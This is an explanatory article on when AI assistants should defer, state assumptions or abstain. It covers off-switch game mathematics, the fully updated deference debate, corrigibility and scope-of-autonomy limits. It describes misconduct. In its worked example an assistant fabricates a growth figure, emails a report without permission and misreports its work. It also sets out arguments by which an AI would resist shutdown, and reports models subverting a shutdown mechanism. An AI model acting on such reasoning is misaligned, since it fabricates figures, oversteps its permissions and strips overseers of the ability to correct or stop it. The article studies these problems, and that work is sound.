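# Deference, stated assumptions and abstention in AI assistants doing long tasks

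## What it means to defer, to state an assumption and to abstain

An AI assistant is a language model that takes requests from a user and, in newer products, acts on them by searching files, running code, editing documents and sending messages. People now give these assistants work that takes hours. No request covers everything, so the assistant eventually meets a question its instructions leave open, a fact it cannot confirm, or a step that nobody clearly approved. It can defer, which means handing the decision back to a person. It can state an assumption, which means going ahead on a guess and telling the user what the guess was. Or it can abstain, which means declining to give the answer or take the step. An assistant that does none of these usually guesses without telling the user.

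### One report, four ways

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of when assistants should ask users questions, describes an assistant that has to produce a quarterly report. The assistant spends 30 actions building the wrong table because it uses calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters (those of the company's accounting year).

Suppose a finance manager asks an AI assistant for "the Q2 revenue report", and her company's fiscal year begins on 1 February. The sales database shows $3.0 million for April, $3.4 million for May, $3.8 million for June and $4.2 million for July. Calendar Q2 (April to June) totals $10.2 million, and fiscal Q2 (May to July) totals $11.4 million. The report template also has a line for growth over the same quarter a year earlier, but the database has no sales from last year.

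In the bad run, the assistant opens the database and then writes a query, which needs a start date. The rows are labeled by calendar month, so it enters 1 April. Over the next thirty actions, it produces totals by product and region, charts, two pages of commentary, and a comparison with a first quarter whose dates are wrong in the same way. On the growth line it enters 8 percent, a figure that suits the tone of the commentary but isn't based on any record. It then emails the report to the department heads, because they received the last one, and tells the manager that the work is complete and that Q2 revenue was $10.2 million. The sums are correct, but readers can't see that they cover the wrong dates for the quarter, and could easily attribute the $1.2 million shortfall to a slow spring.

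The assistant could have prevented this by asking at the second action whether she meant fiscal or calendar quarters. She would have answered in one word, and the thirty actions would have gone into the right table. But asking takes some of her attention, and she may not reply right away. If she is in a meeting until noon, the assistant has to wait or find work that doesn't depend on the answer.

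When the assistant states an assumption, nobody has to wait. It finds the start of the accounting year in the company's annual report, writes to the manager that it is treating Q2 as May to July, and carries on. She needs to reply only if the guess is wrong. She has to see the message for this to work, and she would probably miss a footnote under the ninth chart. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a simpler example. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it only asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota.

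Neither remedy helps with the growth line, since the manager may not know last year's figure either. The assistant should leave the cell blank, tell her that it found no sales records for last year, and say which records it would need to fill it in. It abstains only on that cell and still delivers the rest of the report. Abandoning the whole job over one missing figure would be nearly as unhelpful as making the number up.

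### What the doubt is about

Deference means leaving a decision about goals or permission to the person entitled to make it. Its most visible form is a clarifying question, meant to fill a gap in the request, but an assistant also defers when it follows an instruction it would have advised against. A stated assumption is a guess, about the user's wishes or about the facts, that the assistant reports where the user can see and correct it. Abstention means declining to answer or act because confidence is too low, and saying so. Saying so matters because an assistant that quietly deleted the growth line from the template would have avoided a false statement but still misled the manager.

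Which of these fits depends on the kind of doubt. Whether "Q2" means the fiscal or the calendar quarter is a doubt about what the user wants, and it arises from underspecification, which means that the request lacks information needed to do what the user wants. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deleting information from complete task descriptions to see how assistants cope, and it sorts the gaps by what is missing. That may be the goal (write a summary, but for whom?), a constraint (list the top customers, but by revenue or by number of orders?), an input (use the latest dataset, but stored where?) or the context (send it to the team, but which team?). The paper reserves "underspecification" for requests that nobody could fulfil without the missing information, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several readings that each lead to a complete answer. "Q2"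 has features of both, since either reading produces a finished report but only one produces the report she needs. That also makes it dangerous. In the paper's tests, vague phrases such as "the file" often led assistants into confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the information outright could make the gap easier to notice.

The doubt about the growth figure is factual, and the manager has no special authority to resolve it. The records could resolve it, if anyone can find them. OpenAI therefore wants an assistant to try its own sources, such as file search and the web, before asking the user.

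The doubt about the email is whether the assistant has permission to send it. The manager asked for a report and said nothing about circulating it, so the doubt remains even if the email's contents are perfect and she might be pleased. OpenAI says the assistant should announce steps that the request logically requires, without having to wait for approval, but should get confirmation before doing anything the request does not clearly imply. Under this rule, the assistant can announce the database query and go ahead, but it needs confirmation before emailing the department heads. It may also need to ask someone other than the user. If the finance director decides who sees revenue figures, the manager's approval is not enough.

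Evidence that settles one of these doubts usually doesn't settle the others. An assistant that is 99 percent sure of its revenue total may still not know whether it is allowed to send the total to anyone. Similarly, when a manager confirms that she wants a growth figure, the assistant may still not know what the figure is.

### Deferring to goals and agreeing about facts

Deferring to the manager about quarters can look just like agreeing with her, but the grounds are different. She decides what the task is, so once she says "fiscal", fiscal is correct, and no database could show otherwise. Her belief about revenue doesn't change what the revenue was. If she writes that sales grew 8 percent on last year, and last year's ledger later shows that they fell 2 percent, the assistant should report the fall. She can still drop the growth line, because she chooses what goes in her report.

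Failing to separate questions of fact from the user's own choices is one form of sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the evidence. Under the *Model Spec*, the factual part of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question and whatever opinion she expresses with it. The assistant should largely defer to her on her own choices. It may briefly point out that a decision seems to work against her longer-term aims, but once she understands the concern, it should respect what she decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* attributes this deference to the value the company places on human autonomy. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

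Goals and facts are sometimes hard to separate. If the manager says that the accounting year begins in March, she is making a claim of fact, but the assistant should treat her word as good evidence because she works there. If the annual report gives February, it should show her the conflict before choosing a start date. The problem is worse if the manager has seen the 2 percent fall and still tells the assistant to print 8 percent, because her instruction then contains a false statement. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, the rule against misleading users and third parties is a default that an explicit instruction can override, although OpenAI adds that using its models' output to mislead others may break its usage policies. As written, then, the separation of goals from facts protects the manager from being told what she wants to hear but gives the department heads much less protection. According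 to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Abstaining from doubt and refusing harm

Much of the research literature uses "abstention" both for declining to answer because a reliable answer isn't available and for refusing on grounds of harm. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes both kinds. Its formal version gives each query $x$ and draft answer $y$ three scores between 0 and 1: $a(x)$ for whether anyone could answer the query as it stands, $c(x,y)$ for the model's confidence in its answer, and $h(x,y)$ for how well the query and answer accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score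 is 0 and answers if all are 1. In other cases it may answer in part, under a rule the designer chooses for combining the scores.

This is convenient for someone building a chatbot, since the system has to make a single decision in the end, but it hides a difference that matters to the user. The growth line is blank because the evidence is missing, and the assistant should be able to fill it in once it has last year's ledger. If someone asks for help forging the ledger, better records don't make the request acceptable, and a more capable assistant has more reason to refuse. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it lists the risks its models pose. It separates misunderstood goals (a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files) from mistakes in execution and from harmful instructions, which the assistant may have understood perfectly.

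Pooling the two can also distort a measurement. An assistant that refused more harmful requests would abstain more often by the broad definition, even if it were just as likely to invent a growth figure. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions they should not answer directly, and its grading instructions are closer to the narrow definition. They count "I don't know", an expression of high uncertainty or an objection to the question as abstaining, but not a direct answer without sufficient caveats. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey, which concerns chatbots, has no separate score for permission. A system that only produces text seldom needs permission for actions such as emailing the department heads.

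Being allowed to abstain in the narrow sense does not justify giving up early. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user shows the assistant a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. The assistant should say that it cannot read the label and ask for the name of the medication. Declaring the pill to be ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" are both violations. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The invented 8 percent therefore ranks last and the blank cell third. An assistant cannot choose by the ranking alone, because it does not know whether its answer is right when it writes it. It also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right and a rough idea of how much harm a mistake would do.

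### What changes when the task is long

In a chat, most mistakes about when to ask, guess or abstain are easy to correct, because the user reads every reply and can say that the assistant has the wrong Rochester. Long-horizon work lacks this constant checking. Pu and colleagues define it as dozens to hundreds of actions in sequence, across several stages, with a human who is available but whom the assistant can't consult without drawbacks. They list three: a question interrupts the person, delays the work until they reply, and, if asked too often, reduces their confidence in the assistant. The case for stating a guess in the Rochester example, where a question would take only one line, is stronger when the question pulls a manager out of a meeting.

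A wrong guess also does more damage in a long task. In the bad run, the start date entered at the second action determined every total, the totals shaped the charts, and the commentary explained the charts. Each step took the earlier one as given, and no user was reading in between. Small chances of error at each step also add up over a hundred steps. A blank can affect later steps too. If the report's opening summary draws on the growth line, the assistant has to repeat "no records found" there, or some later step will fill the gap with a plausible number.

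Some steps also cannot be undone. The assistant can rebuild a wrong table in thirty actions, but it cannot take back an email that the department heads have already read. A stated assumption protects the user only while a correction can still help. If the assistant says "I assumed you wanted this sent" after sending the email, the user learns something useful, but too late to stop it. OpenAI therefore wants assistants to prefer steps they can reverse. In its example, an assistant asked to delete old promotional email offers to archive it instead, and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. OpenAI added its principles on side effects and on the scope of autonomy (the agreed limits on what an assistant may do without asking again) in September 2025, as its models moved from chat into work with tools.

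### Origins

The theory of when to abstain, ask or defer is much older than today's AI assistants. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between error and rejection rates. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the study of abstaining classifiers to that paper and to one by Hellman from the same year. In the modern form they describe, a second component, the rejector, withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong, and a human expert can take over those cases. Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, which it rarely does. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*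 (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which his rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly off. The case for asking questions comes from value-of-information theory, which Gulati and colleagues credit to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). The theory values information by how much it is expected to improve a decision, so a question is worth asking when that improvement outweighs the disruption of asking. The case for deference comes from assistance games, the most recent of the three theories. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as games in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff but only the person knows what produces it. The machine has to learn from what the person does, and in a small example called the off-switch game, its uncertainty gives it a reason to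 let the person turn it off.

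## Why an assistant unsure of the goal should defer, and when that reasoning fails

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that maximizes expected value would leave its own off switch alone. The game reduces deference to a single decision. A machine is considering an action, a person knows whether she wants it, and the machine can either go ahead or let her decide. The switch can stand for any chance to stop the machine, so the game also fits the email in the revenue example, where the report is ready but the manager hasn't said whether the department heads should get it.

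### The game with a person who never errs

Let $U$ be the value to the manager of sending the email, on a scale where not sending it counts as 0. She knows $U$. The assistant has only a probability for each possible value of $U$, but its sole aim is to get her the best outcome. It moves first and has three options. It can send the email, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it proceed, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

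Suppose she is rational, in the sense that she lets the email go exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting then yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the best the assistant can do alone. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant gives some probability to the email being good for her and some to it being harmful, and the two values are equal if it is already sure which.

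Suppose sending the email is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because it saves her a chore, and −20 with probability 0.4, because she meant to hold the figures back. Sending without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since she stops the email in the bad case. If the assistant is more confident, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, sending is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5. Waiting is still better, but only by 1, the expected loss it avoids (0.05 × 20). If the interruption is worse for her than a loss of 1, sending without asking is better.

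The argument works only if her decision depends on $U$. If a coin flip decided whether the email went out, waiting in the first case would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the assistant would do better to switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random decision to lightning. A machine learns nothing about its goal from a random power cut, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to one. The same reasoning shows the problem with a machine that takes its objective as given. In a standard decision problem, a machine can replace its uncertainty about rewards with an average and behave exactly as before, because it can't learn more about them. But when a person who knows the rewards can intervene, a machine that uses the average no longer has a reason to listen to her.

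This is a very small assistance game. In longer ones, the machine can watch, ask, act cautiously and revise its guesses, while the person can behave in ways that teach it what she wants.

Teaching matters because an assistant can't always learn a person's goal by watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes a machine that infers a person's goal by assuming that her actions serve it well. If her action is the best one under two different goals, the machine's belief in the right one can stay below certainty even when she acts perfectly. Suppose the manager opens the folder of monthly sales. Someone who wanted fiscal quarters would have to open it, but someone who wanted calendar quarters could equally well open a ready-made quarterly summary. If the assistant starts with even odds and assumes that people choose at random between equally good actions, the probability of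 "fiscal" rises to two-thirds and stops there. The manager can settle the matter by doing something that only a person who wanted fiscal quarters would do, or by saying "fiscal".

### When the person makes mistakes

Managers skim messages between meetings. Suppose this one decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the email is good or bad. In the confident case, waiting is then worth

$$9.5(1-e) - 1\cdot e \;=\; 9.5 - 10.5e$$

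and sending without asking is still worth 8.5. Waiting is better only while $e$ is below 1/10.5, or about 9.5 percent. In the doubtful case, waiting is worth $6 - 14e$ and the best alternative is to switch off for 0, so she can be wrong up to about 43 percent of the time before the assistant should stop consulting her. An assistant with less idea of what she wants should put up with a less reliable supervisor.

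At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if an assistant is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. They don't think this is always a defect. In their example, an autonomous car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's goal is clear, and the toddler couldn't tell a fault from a normal turn.

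Real mistakes are rarely independent of the stakes, and people tend to get the important decisions right. The paper models this with a person who lets an action through with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where this $e$ is the usual mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how noisy she is. With $\beta = 4$, she wrongly stops the +10 email about 7.6 percent of the time and lets the −20 email through less than 1 percent of the time. Waiting in the confident case is then worth about 8.77, just above the 8.5 from sending. With $\beta = 5$ it falls to about 8.35, and the assistant would go ahead without her. When the assistant's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

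$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the rate at which her approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because she doesn't overrule it at random, and this gain grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she did overrule it at random.

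Bell curves and this particular kind of noise are convenient rather than realistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both and find that five numbers are enough: the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $g$ when it is, the average loss $l$ when it isn't, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the person decides correctly in each case. Their proof gives the value of waiting as

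$$p\,r_+\,g \;-\; (1-p)(1-r_-)\,l$$

Separating the two kinds of mistake shows that the confident assistant can have a reason to bypass a nervous manager and consult a careless one, the opposite of what most companies would want. If the nervous manager stops every harmful email but also 12 percent of the good ones, waiting for her is worth 8.36, less than sending. If the careless manager approves every good email and catches only half of the harmful ones, waiting is worth 9, more than sending.

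Both analyses take the assistant's beliefs as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the assistant learns them from a person's choices. In the paper's example, she compares pairs of risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. The assistant fits a statistical model to her answers, then decides whether to serve a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. If her choices are noisy and the assistant is certain about her tastes, asking is never optimal. If she is perfectly rational and the assistant is uncertain, asking is always optimal. If her choices are noisy and the assistant is uncertain, it depends on how noisy and how uncertain they are. When sending a message also carries a penalty, an assistant that is certain never asks, even if she is perfectly rational.

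The three authors also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. Three versions of the machine kept a range of plausible tastes and made broadly similar decisions. A fourth, which kept only its single best estimate, never deferred. The theorem guarantees this, so the simulations illustrate the result more than they test it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build such systems on models that give no measure of uncertainty. That is clearly right in their setup, although a machine that reports a range can still report one that is far too narrow.

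Some apparent human errors come from how the assistant asks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between options she can't rank. The manager might have no settled preference between a bare report at noon and a full one at five. If the assistant insists on an answer, she may pick noon this week and five the next. An assistant that assumes she always has a preference will count the reversal as a mistake and, by the arithmetic above, defer to her less. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons has this flaw, because it makes the person name a winner. The remedy is to let her answer that she can't compare the two.

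### When the starting assumptions are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's probabilities are correct, but a designer or a training process had to supply them, and they may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors in how a machine represents its possible rewards remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The errors can be ordinary programming mistakes, and the machine needn't have a hostile aim.

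Suppose the designers of the revenue assistant described a manager's wishes in terms of speed and completeness and forgot confidentiality. Sending the email is then worth +10 under every goal the assistant can represent. When the manager tells it to stop, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake. More evidence won't help, because the assistant gives zero probability to her caring about confidentiality, and evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

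A less extreme error can still do damage. If the true chance of harm is 40 percent and the designers set it at 5 percent, the assistant will send the email without asking whenever it estimates that she errs more than 9.5 percent of the time. With the correct odds, it would have consulted her unless that estimate exceeded 43 percent. It would also have calculated that sending the email without asking does harm on average.

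Designers can't fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer making a machine more unsure about what an unknown customer wants. The machine's incentive to defer grew, but past a certain point it became less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An assistant that can't tell which plan is better can't choose a sensible one to propose, even if it is willing to be overruled.

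Carey suggests making shutdown depend on less of the system being correct. In the off-switch game, the AI has an incentive to allow shutdown only if the whole set of possible goals, and the probabilities attached to them, are about right. It would be safer if obedience depended only on one small module that engineers had verified. This is still more of an aim than a design, because Carey also finds difficulties with the simple ways of getting such a guarantee within this framework.

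### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. In a long task, this soon stops being true. After three hours, for example, the assistant may have read ledgers that the manager will never open, and the manager may know about a merger that isn't recorded in them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation and finds that the assistant may do better not to ask, even when the person is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and both want the same outcome.

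A file-deletion game illustrates this. A user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Working code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for version 2.0 crashes version 1.0, for a payoff of −5, while code for version 1.0 fails without crashing version 2.0, for −1.

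If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average over all cases is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0.

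Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, as it does in a variant with three versions. The code is now of type A or type B, all six combinations of version and type are equally likely, and the value of running the code in each case is as follows.

| System version (the user sees this) | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

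If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to agree only on version 2.0, which averages 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she allows on 1.1 and 2.0. This averages 4/3. Asking every time would average 7/6, because on version 1.0 she couldn't tell type A, worth +1, from type B, worth −5, and would have to refuse both. The assistant therefore consults her less in this example when she knows more. The full number lets her block the worst combination and allow all the others, but only if she also knows which type of code she is judging. The assistant can tell her that only by asking about type B and not about type A.

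Always asking is an optimal plan if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that she knows. The same holds when one side can tell the other everything it has seen, which is a good reason for the assistant to include its evidence in the question. For example, "Send this to the department heads? The figures for July are still unaudited" gives the manager what she needs to decide well. Partial communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

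In all of these games, the assistant asks less because that serves the person better. This is reassuring if the payoffs in the table match what she actually wants. If the designers got them wrong, the assistant will skip the question just as readily, and she will lose the chance to notice the mistake.

### Fully updated deference

In the argument so far, the assistant learns what the person wants mainly by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if the machine had other sources of information, since it might then disable the off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty to produce deference.

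It imagines a powerful AI that considers three goals equally likely. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers moving toward the switch and infers that the first goal was wrong. The second and third now have even odds. Suppose that doing a perfect job on the true goal scores 100, and that serving the wrong goal scores 0. The best the AI can do on its present knowledge is to score 50 on average. The programmers are less capable but know what they want, and would score 70 if left to themselves. Compared with acting on a guess, shutting down looks good, and this is the case for deference through uncertainty. (It needs the goals to conflict. If the AI could satisfy both halfway at little loss, it would do that instead.)

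The AI could also avoid shutdown, study the programmers until the true goal is clear, and then pursue it. On these numbers, that option scores close to 100. Once the AI has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown today.

An AI that is unsure of the goal defers because it expects human behavior to fit the true goal, and if it does, the AI can learn the goal by watching. Making the goal impossible to learn this way won't keep the AI deferring, because if human behavior has nothing to do with the true goal, the AI has no reason to leave matters to humans. Doubt that can't be resolved doesn't help either, because the AI will average over the possible goals and act as though the average were its fixed goal.

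Defenders of assistance games can reply that it matters whether the AI is right about the 100. If the people's true goal is among the three and the AI reads the evidence correctly, they would be better off leaving it on, and shutting it down would be their mistake. If the AI is wrong about the 100, either its designers left the true goal out of the list or it has made an error of fact, and those problems would need solving anyway. The defenders are right that full updating adds no separate danger for a machine with a sound prior and good judgment.

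But people wanted corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, largely because they doubted that anyone could write a sound prior. It was their safeguard in case the attempt to teach a machine human values went wrong. The reply sets the wrong prior aside as a different problem, even though that is the case the safeguard was meant for. Uncertainty is still useful because it encourages deference while the machine has something left to learn, which may be a long time. But the objection holds once the machine has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion, because uncertainty then offers no protection.

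Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much the same point in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the others in advance. He argued that if they had excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1 percent off, people would still get nearly everything they wanted, and probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He added that "keep observing" is itself an action that the machine can propose and a person can veto. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about, and if it isn't, the original argument for waiting applies. Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain. In his view, under any rule that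 people now know how to write, the machine would by then have settled on values far from real human ones.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. The answer depends on how good a prior people can write and on whether a slightly wrong goal produces slightly bad results or disastrous ones, which the mathematics of the game doesn't determine. With his 0.1 percent figure, Russell assumes the results would be slightly bad, while Yudkowsky assumes they would be disastrous.

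A weaker version of this problem can arise without superintelligence. Suppose the revenue assistant reads two years of the manager's correspondence, and its confidence that she would want the email sent rises from 95 to 99.5 percent. Waiting now beats sending by only 0.1, so the assistant should consult her only if she errs less than about 1 percent of the time, and few people handle their email that carefully. Not being asked saves her some time if the assistant has understood her correctly. But if two years of routine reports have taught it nothing about unannounced results, it will send those without asking when it should have asked.

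### Deference as a rule

The alternative is to require deference directly, whatever the assistant believes about the goal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and colleagues (2015), who define a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. The word "regard" means that the system cooperates even if its creators are mistaken that a correction is needed. *ARCHES* compares an incorrigible system to an employee who behaves badly and is crafty enough to make himself impossible to fire, through legal technicalities or manipulation.

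A rule of this kind helps when the assistant's model of the manager is wrong, because she can stop the assistant without first persuading it. She can also predict how it will respond. If the assistant defers only because it is uncertain, whether "stop" works depends on probabilities she can't see, including its opinion of her judgment. OpenAI sides with the rule in telling its models not to act outside the agreed scope, even for the user's own good.

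Deference that comes from uncertainty has several advantages over a rule requiring deference. An uncertain assistant has a reason to give weight to the person's decision, and it can judge when to ask a question that nobody required. It can handle the case of the toddler in the car without a special exception, whereas a rule has to specify in advance who may give the order. It also has a positive reason to keep its off switch working. Soares and colleagues tried to obtain obedience by adjusting a machine's rewards, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could get was a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. That is a weak guarantee, because any small advantage to disabling the switch would lead the machine to do so.

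Obedience is also hard to combine with competence. In their second 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues summarize Thornley's result that a machine will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers that. A machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. Rewarding obedience doesn't remove the problem if the reward is simply added to the value of everything else the assistant pursues. If an assistant gets 100 points for stopping when told, it will stop unless finishing the job is worth more than 100. A larger reward only raises how much a job must be worth before the assistant refuses to stop.

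Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution with two parts. First, whether the person wants the machine off should depend on what she has told it, so that the machine has no standing preference about the button. Second, obeying that instruction should take lexical priority, meaning that the machine first compares its options by whether they comply, and considers how well they do the job only among those that do. No amount of success at the task can then make up for disobedience. (This is the "non-Archimedean" in the paper's title, which means that one value is infinitely larger than another.) The solution meets the formal requirements, but Benavoli and colleagues admit that a machine would find the pattern hard to learn from examples of human preference. It also protects only the instruction that the designers put first. If the manager is in a meeting when the email goes out, she never says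 "stop", so the assistant has broken no rule.

Neither approach yet describes how developers build assistants. The theorems concern machines that calculate expected value over an explicit list of human goals. Developers train language models by trial and adjustment, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, that process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about someone else's goals. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning, not of AI in general. That is true, but it is of little use to a company that builds language models.

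A model may not follow a rule written into its prompt. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of tasks. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt, which the developer writes, normally takes precedence.

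## Agreeing beforehand on what the assistant may do

The manager can't say "stop" while she is away, so to protect her, she and the assistant have to agree on limits before the work starts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains how to set these out as a scope of autonomy. OpenAI reasons that nobody could confirm every step of a long job, so the assistant must sometimes act alone, and the user should know in advance how far it may go. In its release notes, OpenAI compares the assistant to a consultant working under a scope of work, who may do only what the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to.

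The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* uses a scope to set which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim, such as finding last year's sales ledger. Side effects include the time and money the assistant spends and the data it touches, and the scope should also cover how to trade these off. Without such limits, an assistant told to "produce the report" could decide it needed access to the payroll system and try to get it.

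Sometimes the design of the product sets the scope. A programmer who has switched on "auto-apply code" and asks for a bug fix has already agreed that the assistant may edit the code. For less standard work, the assistant can draft the scope itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and adds "go ahead and book everything". Before booking anything, the assistant replies with a short list covering flights, three hotel nights and local transport. It proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights. The user gave no budget, so "book everything" could be read as permission to pay any price, and a user can more easily correct a proposed figure than notice that one is missing. Approving the list once also saves the user from approving the flight,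 the hotel and the taxi separately.

OpenAI wants a scope to grant only the access the job needs, settle the most consequential doubts about what the user wants, and avoid needless questions both at the start and later. The first aim comes from computer security, where it is called the principle of least privilege. It conflicts with the third because an assistant with very little access has to keep asking for more.

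### Limits that software can enforce

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a partly structured form, so that the platform running the assistant can check and enforce it. Its sample record, `ScopeOfAutonomy`, has fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any constraints on particular tools, plus a free-text field for everything else. If the manager leaves email off the list of allowed tools, the platform can block the message to the department heads even if the assistant is convinced they are waiting for it. If she instead writes "don't circulate this" in the free-text field, she is relying on the assistant to understand and obey it.

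Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope, so the job stops even if a manager forgets about it or goes on leave. The timer can leave work half done, though. If the assistant deletes last quarter's file at 4:59 to make room for the new one, and its time runs out at 5:00, the manager may have neither file. The assistant should save the new file first and keep the old one.

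Some activities are off limits unless an applicable instruction explicitly allows them. OpenAI lists hacking, deception, acquiring resources, self-modification and creating sub-agents, which are AI processes that take on part of the job. Each sub-agent can spend money, send data and make mistakes out of the manager's sight. If she allows sub-agents, the assistant must make sure that they, and any sub-agents they create, work within the same scope and respect later changes to it, including an order to stop.

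"The same scope" needs careful wording when the limit is a number. Suppose the manager allows $20 of computing and the assistant creates four sub-agents, each with its own copy of the record. Together the five could spend $100 without any of them breaking its limit. She should set a total for the whole job. A two-hour time limit has a similar problem because it starts again with each new sub-agent. A deadline of 5 p.m. avoids this because it is the same for all of them.

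### Side effects within the scope

An assistant can stay within its scope and still do the job in a damaging way. OpenAI therefore asks the assistant to keep its actions proportionate to the task and to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm that the user might not have intended to allow.

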